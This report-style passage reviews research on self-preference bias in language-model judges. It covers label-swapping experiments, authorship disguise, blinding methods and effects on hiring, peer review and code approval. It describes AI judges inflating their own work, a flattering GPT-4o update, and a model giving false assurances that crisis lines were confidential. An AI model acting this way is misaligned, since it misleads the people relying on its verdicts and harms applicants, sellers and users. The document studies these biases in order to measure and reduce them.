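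The answers that humans label have to be a random sample, and the raters must not know who wrote each answer or how the judge voted. The sample also has to cover each group that the study compares. *Play Favorites* recommends drawing separate samples by criterion and by whether the evaluated model belongs to the autorater's family, because the autorater's errors differ between those groups. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of judge and evaluated model separately. With eight judges and eight authors, there are 64 pairs, and even 50 human labels per pair would require 3,200 labels. The corrected result is also only as accurate as the human labels, so if the raters favour padded answers, the corrected estimate will be biased towards them too.

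## Hiding and swapping author labels

Researchers can test for self-preference without measuring an answer's quality by keeping the answer the same and changing what the judge can tell about its author. They can remove the author's name, attach a false one or disguise the writing. Two experiments from August and September 2026 did this and reached nearly opposite results. In one, judges showed no self-preference when the work was unlabelled but reacted clearly to labels. The other found strong self-preference in unlabelled work and hardly any reaction to names.

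### Does recognition cause preference?

The idea that a judge favours its own text because it recognises it goes back to Panickssery and colleagues. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed a model two summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred. The recognition and preference scores are the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over the two orders in which the pair was shown, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

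The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to pick out its own summaries. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks. The table shows how some of these copies did on the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained to recognise its CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.96 | 0.97 |
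| Trained to recognise its XSUM summaries | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained to pick the CNN/DailyMail summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Recognition and preference rise and fall together, which Panickssery and colleagues took as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. The last two rows suggest a simpler explanation. Those copies weren't trained to dislike their own work, but they apparently kept choosing the longer text whatever the question, and GPT-3.5's summaries were presumably shorter. The two prompts are very similar, and both require the answer "1" or "2". The copies trained on recognition may likewise have learned to choose text with GPT-3.5's features, and kept doing so when prompted for a preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't fully establish the cause.

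Without special training, models recognise their own writing inconsistently. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, the average probability it gave to having written the summary was 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises later studies with mixed results. In one, some models were clearly better than chance. In another, models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that only a small minority of the models tested ever named themselves as the source of a text.

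Panickssery and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by adding a note after each summary that named its source, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.71 without labels, 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, the corresponding figures were 0.91, 0.94 and 0.89. The swap affected GPT-3.5 less than GPT-4 on XSUM, and did not affect Llama 2. A label can therefore reverse a verdict, depending on the judge and how strongly it prefers one of the texts without labels.

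### Familiar text

The main rival explanation is that judges like familiar text. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gives to each token in view of the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were picked at random from four equally likely ones. Text that is more familiar to the model has lower perplexity.

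Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They could calculate perplexity for six open-weight judges. Most of these favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. Each judge's own answers were, on average, more predictable to it than other models' answers. But when the researchers compared pairs with similar differences in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as anyone else's, which fits the explanation that self-preference is a by-product of favouring predictable text.

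GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, is missing from this evidence because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for it. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other one. Errors in the human votes could explain part of that gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer so often that if one vote in 20 went to the wrong answer, more than a third of those 278 pairs would be mislabelled.

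Familiarity can't explain the effect of swapped labels either, because the text stays the same.

### A test without any prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the influence of writing style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. Because all the sentences came from the same pool, their wording could not reveal which model had picked them.

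The same ten models then scored every selection three times, without labels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The criteria were originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

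To separate quality from favouritism, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = constant + β × own + judge + selector + selection + error

"Own" again marks the judge's own work. The "judge" term accounts for how strict or lenient each judge is, the "selector" term for how well each model chooses, and the "selection" term for repeated scores of the same selection. For the eight judges that distinguished adequately between selections, the self-preference β was +0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With the other two judges included, it was +0.18 points. Individual judges could still favour or disfavour their own work even if the average was near zero. When the researchers let β vary among all ten judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points.

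#### True and false labels

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 selections by other models that the judge had scored almost identically without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so each label was true half of the time. The table gives the average scores.

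| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 (true) | 4.50 (false) |
| Another model | 4.91 (false) | 4.48 (true) |

Scores differ by more than 0.4 points between the columns and hardly at all between the rows. An experiment with only true labels would have compared 4.92 with 4.48, and could not have separated the effect of the label from that of authorship. The false labels show that the difference follows the label. This difference ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. However, the similarity between the rows isn't further evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had chosen selections that the judge already scored alike.

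All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. To find out whether the "own" label raised scores or the other label lowered them, the researchers compared both with the unlabelled scores from the first experiment. Six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored selections 0.30 points higher when they were labelled as its own and 0.34 points lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

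The split into a bonus and a penalty is less certain than the gap between the labels. As printed in the paper, the labelled prompt opens with a sentence that also describes the elements as picked for being most useful for a story. The unlabelled prompt has no such sentence, and that difference alone might change the scores. The phrase "another language model" could also lower a score because it attributes the work to a machine, whether or not the judge contrasts that machine with itself. A third label that mentioned a person, or an unspecified source, would help to separate these effects.

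Labels also affected judgments of ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the score for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. If only feasibility had been measured, judges would have appeared to be harsher on work labelled as their own.

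### The same answers with names attached

The Stanford medical study found the reverse pattern. Ansari and colleagues took 200 of their 620 questions and had all eight judges rank the answers again with each author model's name shown. The judges placed their own answers an average of 1.24 positions higher than the outside judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. The drop of 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148) is small but statistically clear. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mostly from features of the text, such as style, formatting or habits of reasoning.

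The studies disagree about unlabelled work and about labels, and the two disagreements probably have different causes.

For unlabelled work, the most likely cause of the difference is the material. A medical answer contains wording, formatting and factual claims, all of which may appeal to the model that produced them, whereas a set of story elements contains only choices. Those choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to trace 50.7% of the selections to the right model, against 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not, on average, favour selections that reflected their own taste. The bias in medicine therefore seems to involve something beyond such taste. This could be style, but a judge may also repeat the misunderstandings behind its own answer and so mark that answer as correct.

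Different statistical controls are a less likely cause, because both studies in effect compare how a judge treats its own work with how other judges treat the same work. Even the higher estimate from Chae and colleagues, 0.18 points with all ten judges, is only 3% of the distance from 1 to 7, while the Stanford bias is 18% of the distance from first place to last.

#### A name is not the same as "your own"

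The most important feature of the labels is probably their wording. "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while "GPT-5.6 Terra" does so only if the judge can recognise that name as its own. Similarly, favouritism in Anthropic's tests with labelled transcripts was strongest when the system prompt identified the judge as Claude.

Model names also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. All three then judged the posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false ones. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no label and 11% when they carried its name. Claude gave its own posts 47% without labels, 60% under its own name and 18% under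 Gemini's. Gemini's drop under its own name is the opposite of self-preference, and suggests that the name "Gemini" counted against a post for Gemini as well as for the other judges.

The study is small, with ten titles, and reports no margins of error. Its figures also contradict its claim that judges consistently favoured whatever they believed to be their own. In one set of false labels, Claude gave 54% of its votes to posts that were labelled "ChatGPT" but that Claude had written, so even strong labels did not erase the effect of the text.

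The Stanford measure would not detect such a reputation effect. It measures the difference between a judge's ranking and the outside judges' rankings, and in the named condition all of them saw the names. If the name "Claude Opus 5" moved an answer up one place for every judge, the difference would stay the same. The drop of 0.094 therefore shows that judges did not react more favourably to their own names than other judges did, but names could still have affected the rankings.

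The difference between ranks and scores explains less. Saraf and colleagues found larger label effects on votes for the best post, up to 50 percentage points, than on quality scores, where no shift exceeded 12, so letting the judge compare eight answers directly may not weaken a label's effect. Claude Opus 5 had little room to raise its own answers, but the two Qwen models had plenty, and their bias barely changed either.

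A direct test would repeat the Stanford rankings, replacing the names with "your own answer" and "another model's answer". If the bias grew, the wording would be responsible; otherwise, the explanation would have to lie in the task.

### Removing the name leaves the style

In the Stanford study, the prompt for the blind condition told judges not to infer which model had written an answer. An instruction like this doesn't remove clues to authorship, and researchers can't verify that a judge has followed it.

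Unlabelled text still contains many clues to which model wrote it. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished the output of five chat systems with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. In that research, accuracy was still 88.9% with the words of each text in random order, and 73.1% from formatting marks such as headings and bullet points alone. For computer code, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites 95.4% accuracy in matching programs to five models.

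These classifiers learned from labelled examples, which a judge doesn't have when judging, so their success doesn't prove that a judge can name the author. But the features that make the author identifiable can influence a judge even if it can't name the author, as they would if it preferred text with low perplexity.

Rewriting a passage can remove many of the clues to which model wrote it. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested whether a word-based classifier could identify the writer from among seven models, where guessing would be right 14% of the time.

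| Treatment of the passages | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Rewriting in a different style | 29.0% |

A second classifier's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the change of style. That is below chance, which suggests that the new style misled the classifier rather than removing every trace of the author. A classifier trained on rewritten passages might recover some of the lost accuracy.

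Simple paraphrasing is a less dependable way to hide authorship. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that a classifier can still identify the source of a text after paraphrasing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that summarising a text makes its source harder to identify, but a summary also leaves out part of the answer the judge is supposed to assess.

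### What happens when researchers disguise the text

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising who wrote an answer reduces self-preference as well as self-recognition. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. A model acting as judge then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge voted for its own answer although only the other model was right.

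For the first disguise, an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced just two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and voted for the correct answer more often. The table gives the figures for four additional judges.

| Judge | Votes for the correct answer, before | After | Recognition of own answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
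| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is modest, and three of the four judges still voted for their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition also changed little. Mistral Small gained the most accuracy, although it had hardly recognised its own answers before. Mahbub and Feng attribute the gain mainly to reduced recognition, but these figures fit at least as well with a judge that reacts to familiar wording without recognising it as its own.

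For the second disguise, the researchers had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-preference and recognition rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once the style no longer differs. If the judge would choose option B itself, it can infer that the answer choosing B is its own. Removing this clue would require changing the content.

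Mahbub and Feng then set the two influences against each other by pairing each option with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when their own reasoning accompanied it, while the weaker ones became less willing. So for strong judges at least, the writing had an influence separate from agreement with the conclusion.

#### The cost to quality

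A disguise is useful only if it doesn't change the quality of the answer. If rewriting makes a judge's answer clumsier, the judge will vote for it less often even if the judge's bias hasn't changed. Mahbub and Feng checked the synonym swaps by showing that judges reacted much more strongly to changes in their own answers than to the same changes in other models' answers. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap. Five people, who didn't know which version was which, compared the versions of each answer, and the comparisons showed no difference in quality.

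Over all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was correct, the swaps raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The drop may have occurred because the researchers edited only the judge's own answer, which can make it less attractive even when it is right. They did not test editing both answers. A replication should treat both alike, since otherwise the editing itself distinguishes one from the other.

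Heavier rewriting needs more checks. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) flags a paraphrase if it scores below 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the original, is less than half or more than one and a half times as long, breaks off early, or turns into a refusal. For a sample, another model also tests whether the original and the paraphrase logically imply each other. These filters catch gross failures, but they would probably miss the loss of one warning about kidney disease from a medical answer, which could matter more than any change in style.

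Code allows a better check, because tests can show whether restyling changed what a program does. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs and discarded the 2% whose output differed from the original's on any test. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty code with correct code by GPT-4o, restyling raised its rate of correct votes from 39% to 50%. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the rate stayed at 37%.

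If a Claude model rewrites every answer, as in the research proposals of Chae and colleagues, the rewritten answers may be more familiar to a Claude judge than to the other judges. Using a rewriter from a company with no judge in the study reduces this risk.

### Four levels of blinding and how to check them

A study can hide authorship from the judge, from the human raters who supply the anchor and from the analysts. The first step is to remove every stated author from what the judge sees, including any mention an answer makes of its own model or developer. A file name or a fixed position in the list can also reveal the author. Researchers can check this step almost completely by searching the exact text of every prompt for model and company names and confirming that each author's answers appeared equally often in each position.

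The second level is disguising the style, which requires a recognition test before and after the rewriting. The judge is shown two answers and must pick the one it wrote, in a separate conversation so that the question can't influence its verdict. With about 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a score near 50% from one of 60%. A score above 50% doesn't prove recognition, because the judge may simply pick the better answer. Outside judges should therefore get the same pairs and the same question. If they pick the judge's answers just as often, its score isn't evidence that it recognises its own work. A classifier trained on the rewritten answers provides a stricter check, since it may find clues that the judge's choices don't reveal.

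Measuring the bias in practice requires the original answers as well as the disguised ones, because judges in actual use read undisguised text. The difference in bias between the two versions estimates how much of it depends on style, provided that the rewriting has left quality unchanged.

At the third level, the human raters don't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge voted. People who use chat models every day may still recognise a model by its tone or its bullet points. To measure this, researchers can ask the raters to guess the source, but only after they have finished rating, so that the question doesn't start them looking for clues. Raters may also guess correctly without recognising the model, because those who think highly of one company's models will tend to credit them with the best answers, and will often be right if those models are the best. It helps to ask for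 the reason behind each guess, and to compare ratings by people who guessed correctly with ratings of the same answers by people who didn't.

At the last level, which concerns the analysts, a colleague can replace the labels "own" and "other" in the data with X and Y and keep the key. The analysts then decide how to treat ties, refusals and unusable judges before they learn which group is which. A time-stamped copy of the finished analysis code, made before the key is released, proves that they did so. Before the release, the analysts should also write down their guess about which group is which. A bias as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's, nearly three places out of eight, would be easy to spot even in coded data. In that case the codes offer little protection, and the analysts have to set these rules before they see any results.

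## Effects on decisions

A judge that overrates its own work does little practical harm unless it changes which job candidate, model or piece of code somebody chooses. Whether it does depends on the size of the bias and on how far apart the options are without it. The average shift in scores is therefore not enough to work out how many choices change. If a judge adds 0.3 points to its own answers, many choices will change when better rivals would usually lead by 0.1 points without the bias, but none will when they would always lead by a full point.

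The effect of a judge's bias also depends on how scores are turned into choices. In the Stanford medical study, Ansari and colleagues compared the scores each judge gave its own answers with the scores the other judges gave them. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, presumably because it marked everyone strictly. Having Terra as the judge would therefore hurt its own answers if a hospital accepted every answer that scored at least 4, but help them if the hospital took only the top-ranked answer. Qwen 3.5 122B, by contrast, scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the other judges did, but ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers. A test should record the choice itself, because scores alone would give the wrong practical effect for both judges.

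### Choosing a model from the Stanford rankings

Suppose a hospital wants to license the model with the best average rank. The table shows the six leading models. The last two columns are this report's calculations, based on the published mean ranks and how often each judge ranked its own answers above the others.

| Model | Average rank, all eight judges | Without the model's own vote | In the model's own rankings |
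|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 3.65 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 4.07 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 4.67 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 4.47 | 3.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 4.71 | 4.02 |

Opus 5's own bias hardly matters, because it is still more than 1.6 places ahead of Terra without its vote. The five models behind it are within 1.25 places of one another, so even one vote in eight can change their order. Without the models' own votes, Sonnet 5 overtakes Sol.

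The effect is much larger with a single judge. Sol ranked its own answers above 6.3 of their seven rivals on average, so at most one model could have a better average in Sol's rankings. As the sole judge, Sol would therefore move itself from fourth place to first or second.

Using Terra as the only judge would change the winner, whereas Opus 5's own bias would not, because Opus 5 already leads. In Terra's rankings, its own answers beat an average of 6.56 of seven rivals, which gives them an average rank of 1.44. Even if they always beat the six rivals other than Opus 5, they must have beaten Opus 5's answers on at least 56% of questions, so Opus 5's average rank can be no better than 1.56. A hospital that relied on Terra alone would therefore have licensed Terra.

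Without the physicians' review, nobody can say whether Terra would have been the worse choice. The result also depends on the hospital's rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a better average rank than Sol but came first in only 1.3% of the rankings, compared with 8.3% for Sol.

### Screening résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring, where choices affect people more directly. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each read the résumés without the opening summary and wrote a new summary of similar length. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, or with another model's, and picked the stronger. The models saw only the two summaries, in random order and without labels.

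The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After adjusting for measurable features such as length, tone and sentence structure, Xu and colleagues estimated the bias at 67% to 82%. Each figure is the difference between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary in about 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%.

The results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with other models'. With the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself by 12 points over GPT-4o and by 15.5 over Llama 3.3 70B. Llama showed little bias, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human raters as the anchor instead, none of the biases was statistically significant. Each comparison had only three raters and 30 pairs per rater, so a large bias could have gone undetected. For example, one estimate of 12.9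 points has a 95% interval from −21.9 to 47.3.

Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for machine-written text in general. Testing this would require having GPT-4o choose between DeepSeek's summaries and the human ones, which the researchers did not do. If GPT-4o also picked DeepSeek's in 91% of pairs, its own authorship would explain none of the 82%.

The researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, a model acted as judge and chose four of ten résumés. The résumés came from five candidates, who each appeared once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. Averaged over three judges, the machine-written versions were between 23% and 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a difference in percentage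 points between selection rates, the machine-written versions took about 3.5 of the four places in the most affected occupation. If it is a relative increase, they took about 2.5.

No employer hired or rejected anyone based on these choices. The simulation also gives style an unusually large influence, because each candidate competes against a copy with the same qualifications. Real applicants differ in experience, and a preference for one summary style would often be too weak to outweigh those differences. How often such a preference would decide a real shortlist depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off.

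Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the summaries reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Putting GPT-4o on a panel with two very small Llama models and taking a majority vote reduced the bias to 30%. But two random votes in place of the Llama models' would have halved the bias to 41%, and would also have halved the panel's ability to spot a better summary. One of the two small models, Llama 3.2 3B, gave contradictory answers on nearly every pair in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A lower bias figure therefore doesn't mean that the panel would choose better candidates.

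### Recommending products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour things that another model has described. A model had to recommend one of two products, research papers or films. The two descriptions it read were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model, and it saw them in both orders. Human assistants chose between the same pairs without knowing who had written each description.

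| Items | Models choose GPT-4's description | People choose GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| 109 products | 89% | 36% |
| 100 papers | 78% | 61% |
| 250 films | 70% | 58% |

The difference on products is large enough to suggest that models and people have different preferences, although the human figures come from only 13 assistants, six for each type of item. For papers and films, the models may have preferred GPT-4's text in large part because it was better written, since people also tended to choose it.

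This study can separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for machine text in general, because different models chose between the same descriptions. In an earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 89% of the time, and Mixtral 8x22B did so 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own descriptions over the human ones 74% of the time. If models mainly favoured their own text, GPT-4 should have chosen its descriptions more often than the other models did, and GPT-3.5 should have chosen its own more often than it chose GPT-4's.

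The two biases harm a seller who writes without a model equally, but they call for different remedies. Replacing GPT-4 with a judge from another company would help against self-preference but would not help this seller. These choices were also simulated, and because each pair described the same item, a buyer could not have made a wrong choice.

### Peer review at real conferences

Research conferences provide the only large body of evidence here on decisions that took effect. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had suggested a strong bias in a simulation, where model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by a language model and 49% of papers written by people. For real conferences, *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written with a model's help gave higher scores, and that papers with such reviews were more likely to be accepted.

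In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as model-assisted if the share was above 15%. Their main analysis used the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, which also publishes the reviews of rejected papers.

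Most of the apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Across all papers, model-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews, by 0.25 points for papers written without a model and 0.63 points for model-assisted papers. After adjusting for research area, the difference between these two gaps was 0.376 points. Among the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, it was 0.096 points (p = 0.058). The researchers attribute the part that disappeared to paper quality, because model-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers whether or not a model had helped write them, and a larger share of the weak papers were model-assisted.

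Sharma and colleagues also examined final decisions at ICLR, where a senior reviewer called an area chair reads the reviews and writes a "metareview" recommending acceptance or rejection. Papers with similar scores were more likely to be accepted if a model had helped to write the metareview. The estimate corresponds to raising a paper's chance from 50% to about 55%. But the published margin of error, 0.01 around an estimate of 0.214 on the regression's scale, is too small to be right. By this report's calculation, the margin could not be below about 0.04 even with all of the roughly 32,500 papers in the study. Area chairs who use a model may also differ from those who don't.

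When GPT-4o wrote the metareviews for 230 papers on its own, it accepted 44, whereas the area chairs had accepted 107. However, area chairs who used a model were more generous than those who didn't. Researchers therefore can't predict the outcome by testing the model alone when a person makes the final decision.

These data can't show whether a model favours its own text. The detection method doesn't identify which model helped to write a paper or a review, so it can't pick out the pairs in which the same model helped with both.

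### Choosing and approving code

Some studies of code do separate the two preferences. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between unlabelled solutions to short Python exercises, and a model that had written neither solution judged the same pairs. When only one solution included a docstring, a short description of what the code does, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the documented one 84% of the time. Claude usually documents its code, so this could reflect self-preference, but it also picked the documented solution 76% of the time when it judged a pair by Gemini and DeepSeek. After the researchers removed such surface features, no judge had a significant preference for its own code.

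*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. Nobody tracked whether developers then merged the code into the main program. Ratings may still lead directly to action, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that in automated pipelines a model's verdict may trigger or block the next step.

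### What a decision-linked outcome needs

To measure how a judge's verdict affects a decision, researchers need to know the default, which is what would have happened without the verdict. In choosing a model, the default might be to keep the current one, and in code review it might be to leave a change unmerged until a person has read it. The default also applies if the judge refuses to answer or contradicts itself when the order of the options changes, so every case has a definite result, including those that other designs have to discard.

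Researchers also need a later measure of whether the choice was right, from a source other than the judge. For code, this could be whether developers had to undo the change within a month. But rejected options often leave no evidence. An unmerged change can't cause a fault, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, researchers can have two judges assess every case and, when they disagree, pick at random whose verdict takes effect. Choices between models are easier to check, because both models can answer the same questions and experts can assess all the answers.

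The second judge also makes it possible to separate self-preference from ordinary error. It should come from another company and assess the same cases. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which checks automated reviewers with a panel of three judges, warns that a judge that is lenient towards all models will also seem to favour its own family. The two judges should therefore be compared on other models' work too. For example, the first judge might approve 80% of its own model's changes and the second judge 70% of the same changes. If they approve 75% and 68% of other models' changes, 7 of the 10 percentage points between them reflect general leniency and only 3 suggest self-preference.

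The experiment by Guey and Bougault on verified corrections comes close to this design. The faulty draft stayed unchanged by default, and the model that wrote it and another model each decided whether to apply the same edit. Their decisions had no consequences, however, because nobody was going to use the drafts.

Some companies already keep part of the necessary record. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system at GA technologies that runs inside a developer's coding assistant. Kleene comments on a code change before a colleague sees it, and in completed interactive sessions the developer records a decision on every comment. To test for self-preference, the company would also need to record which model wrote the code, run a second judge on the same changes and check later whether the developer's decision was right.

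With such a record, researchers can report how often self-preference leaves users with a worse answer. Suppose a judge chooses which answers to send to doctors, and its self-preference changes 5 of every 100 choices. If blinded physicians see no difference in three of those cases and prefer the rejected answer in the other two, the bias makes 2% of all choices worse.

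## Testing the product people use

Most of the studies described so far tested bare models, which researchers ran on their own computers or called through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. A researcher using an API picks the model by name and writes the whole prompt. When someone uses a chat app or a company's grading tool, other people have already made most of these choices.

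### What surrounds the model

Each part of a deployed system can change its judgments, so researchers need to record every part for others to repeat the study.

| Part of the system | How it could affect self-preference | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Another version may have another bias | Exact version name, reasoning effort, time of every request |
| System prompt | It may tell the judge which model it is | Full text, or the product, plan and date if the text is secret |
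| Tools | Running code can expose errors, and a web search can reveal an author | Tools switched on, every use and its result |
| Memory of earlier chats | It may contain the answer being judged | Whether memory was on, and what the account had done before |
| Routing between models | One model may write the answer and another judge it | The model behind each response, if the product shows it |
| Safety filters and fallback models | A filter may block a verdict or hand the request to another model | Every refusal, warning and change of model |

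Memory and routing can undermine a test without anyone noticing. If the judge wrote an answer last week and the product's memory gives it access to that chat, the evaluation is no longer blind. Routing can also mean that the model grading an answer is not the one that wrote it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent some requests to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model, and smaller models took over once users reached their limits. If the reasoning model writes an essay and the fast one grades it, the test measures preference for output from the same model family rather than for the grader's own output.

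Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model handled some conversations about mental health worse than its predecessor. For example, it gave unconditional assurances that crisis lines were confidential. The problems appeared mainly on the public API without a system prompt. Anthropic then strengthened the system prompt for its chat product, claude.ai, which reduced the problems there. A researcher who tested only the API would have overestimated how often claude.ai users encountered them.

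Testing a model through the API without a system prompt could understate self-preference. In Anthropic's transcript tests, some judges favoured Claude most when the system prompt identified them as Claude, as the prompts Anthropic publishes for claude.ai do.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a system adds many sources of variance. It therefore makes sense to run the same pairs through both the API and the product. If only the product shows a bias, researchers can add its system prompt and tools to the API version one at a time until the bias appears. This works only for parts they can copy, which excludes secret prompts and most routers.

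### Versions that change under the same name

A product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A study that used ChatGPT as a judge throughout that week would have mixed results from two versions of the model under one name. APIs usually offer dated versions, and researchers should use those where they can, but they would still be relying on the provider to run the version it names.

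*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. The researchers could measure this because both versions were available under separate names.

If the provider doesn't announce a change, outsiders have to infer it from the outputs, because models often give the wrong version when asked. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. It involves collecting several answers to each of a set of prompts from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's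 open-weight Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own release. Compressing a model to save memory also changes its answers, so this doesn't prove that those companies had substituted another model.

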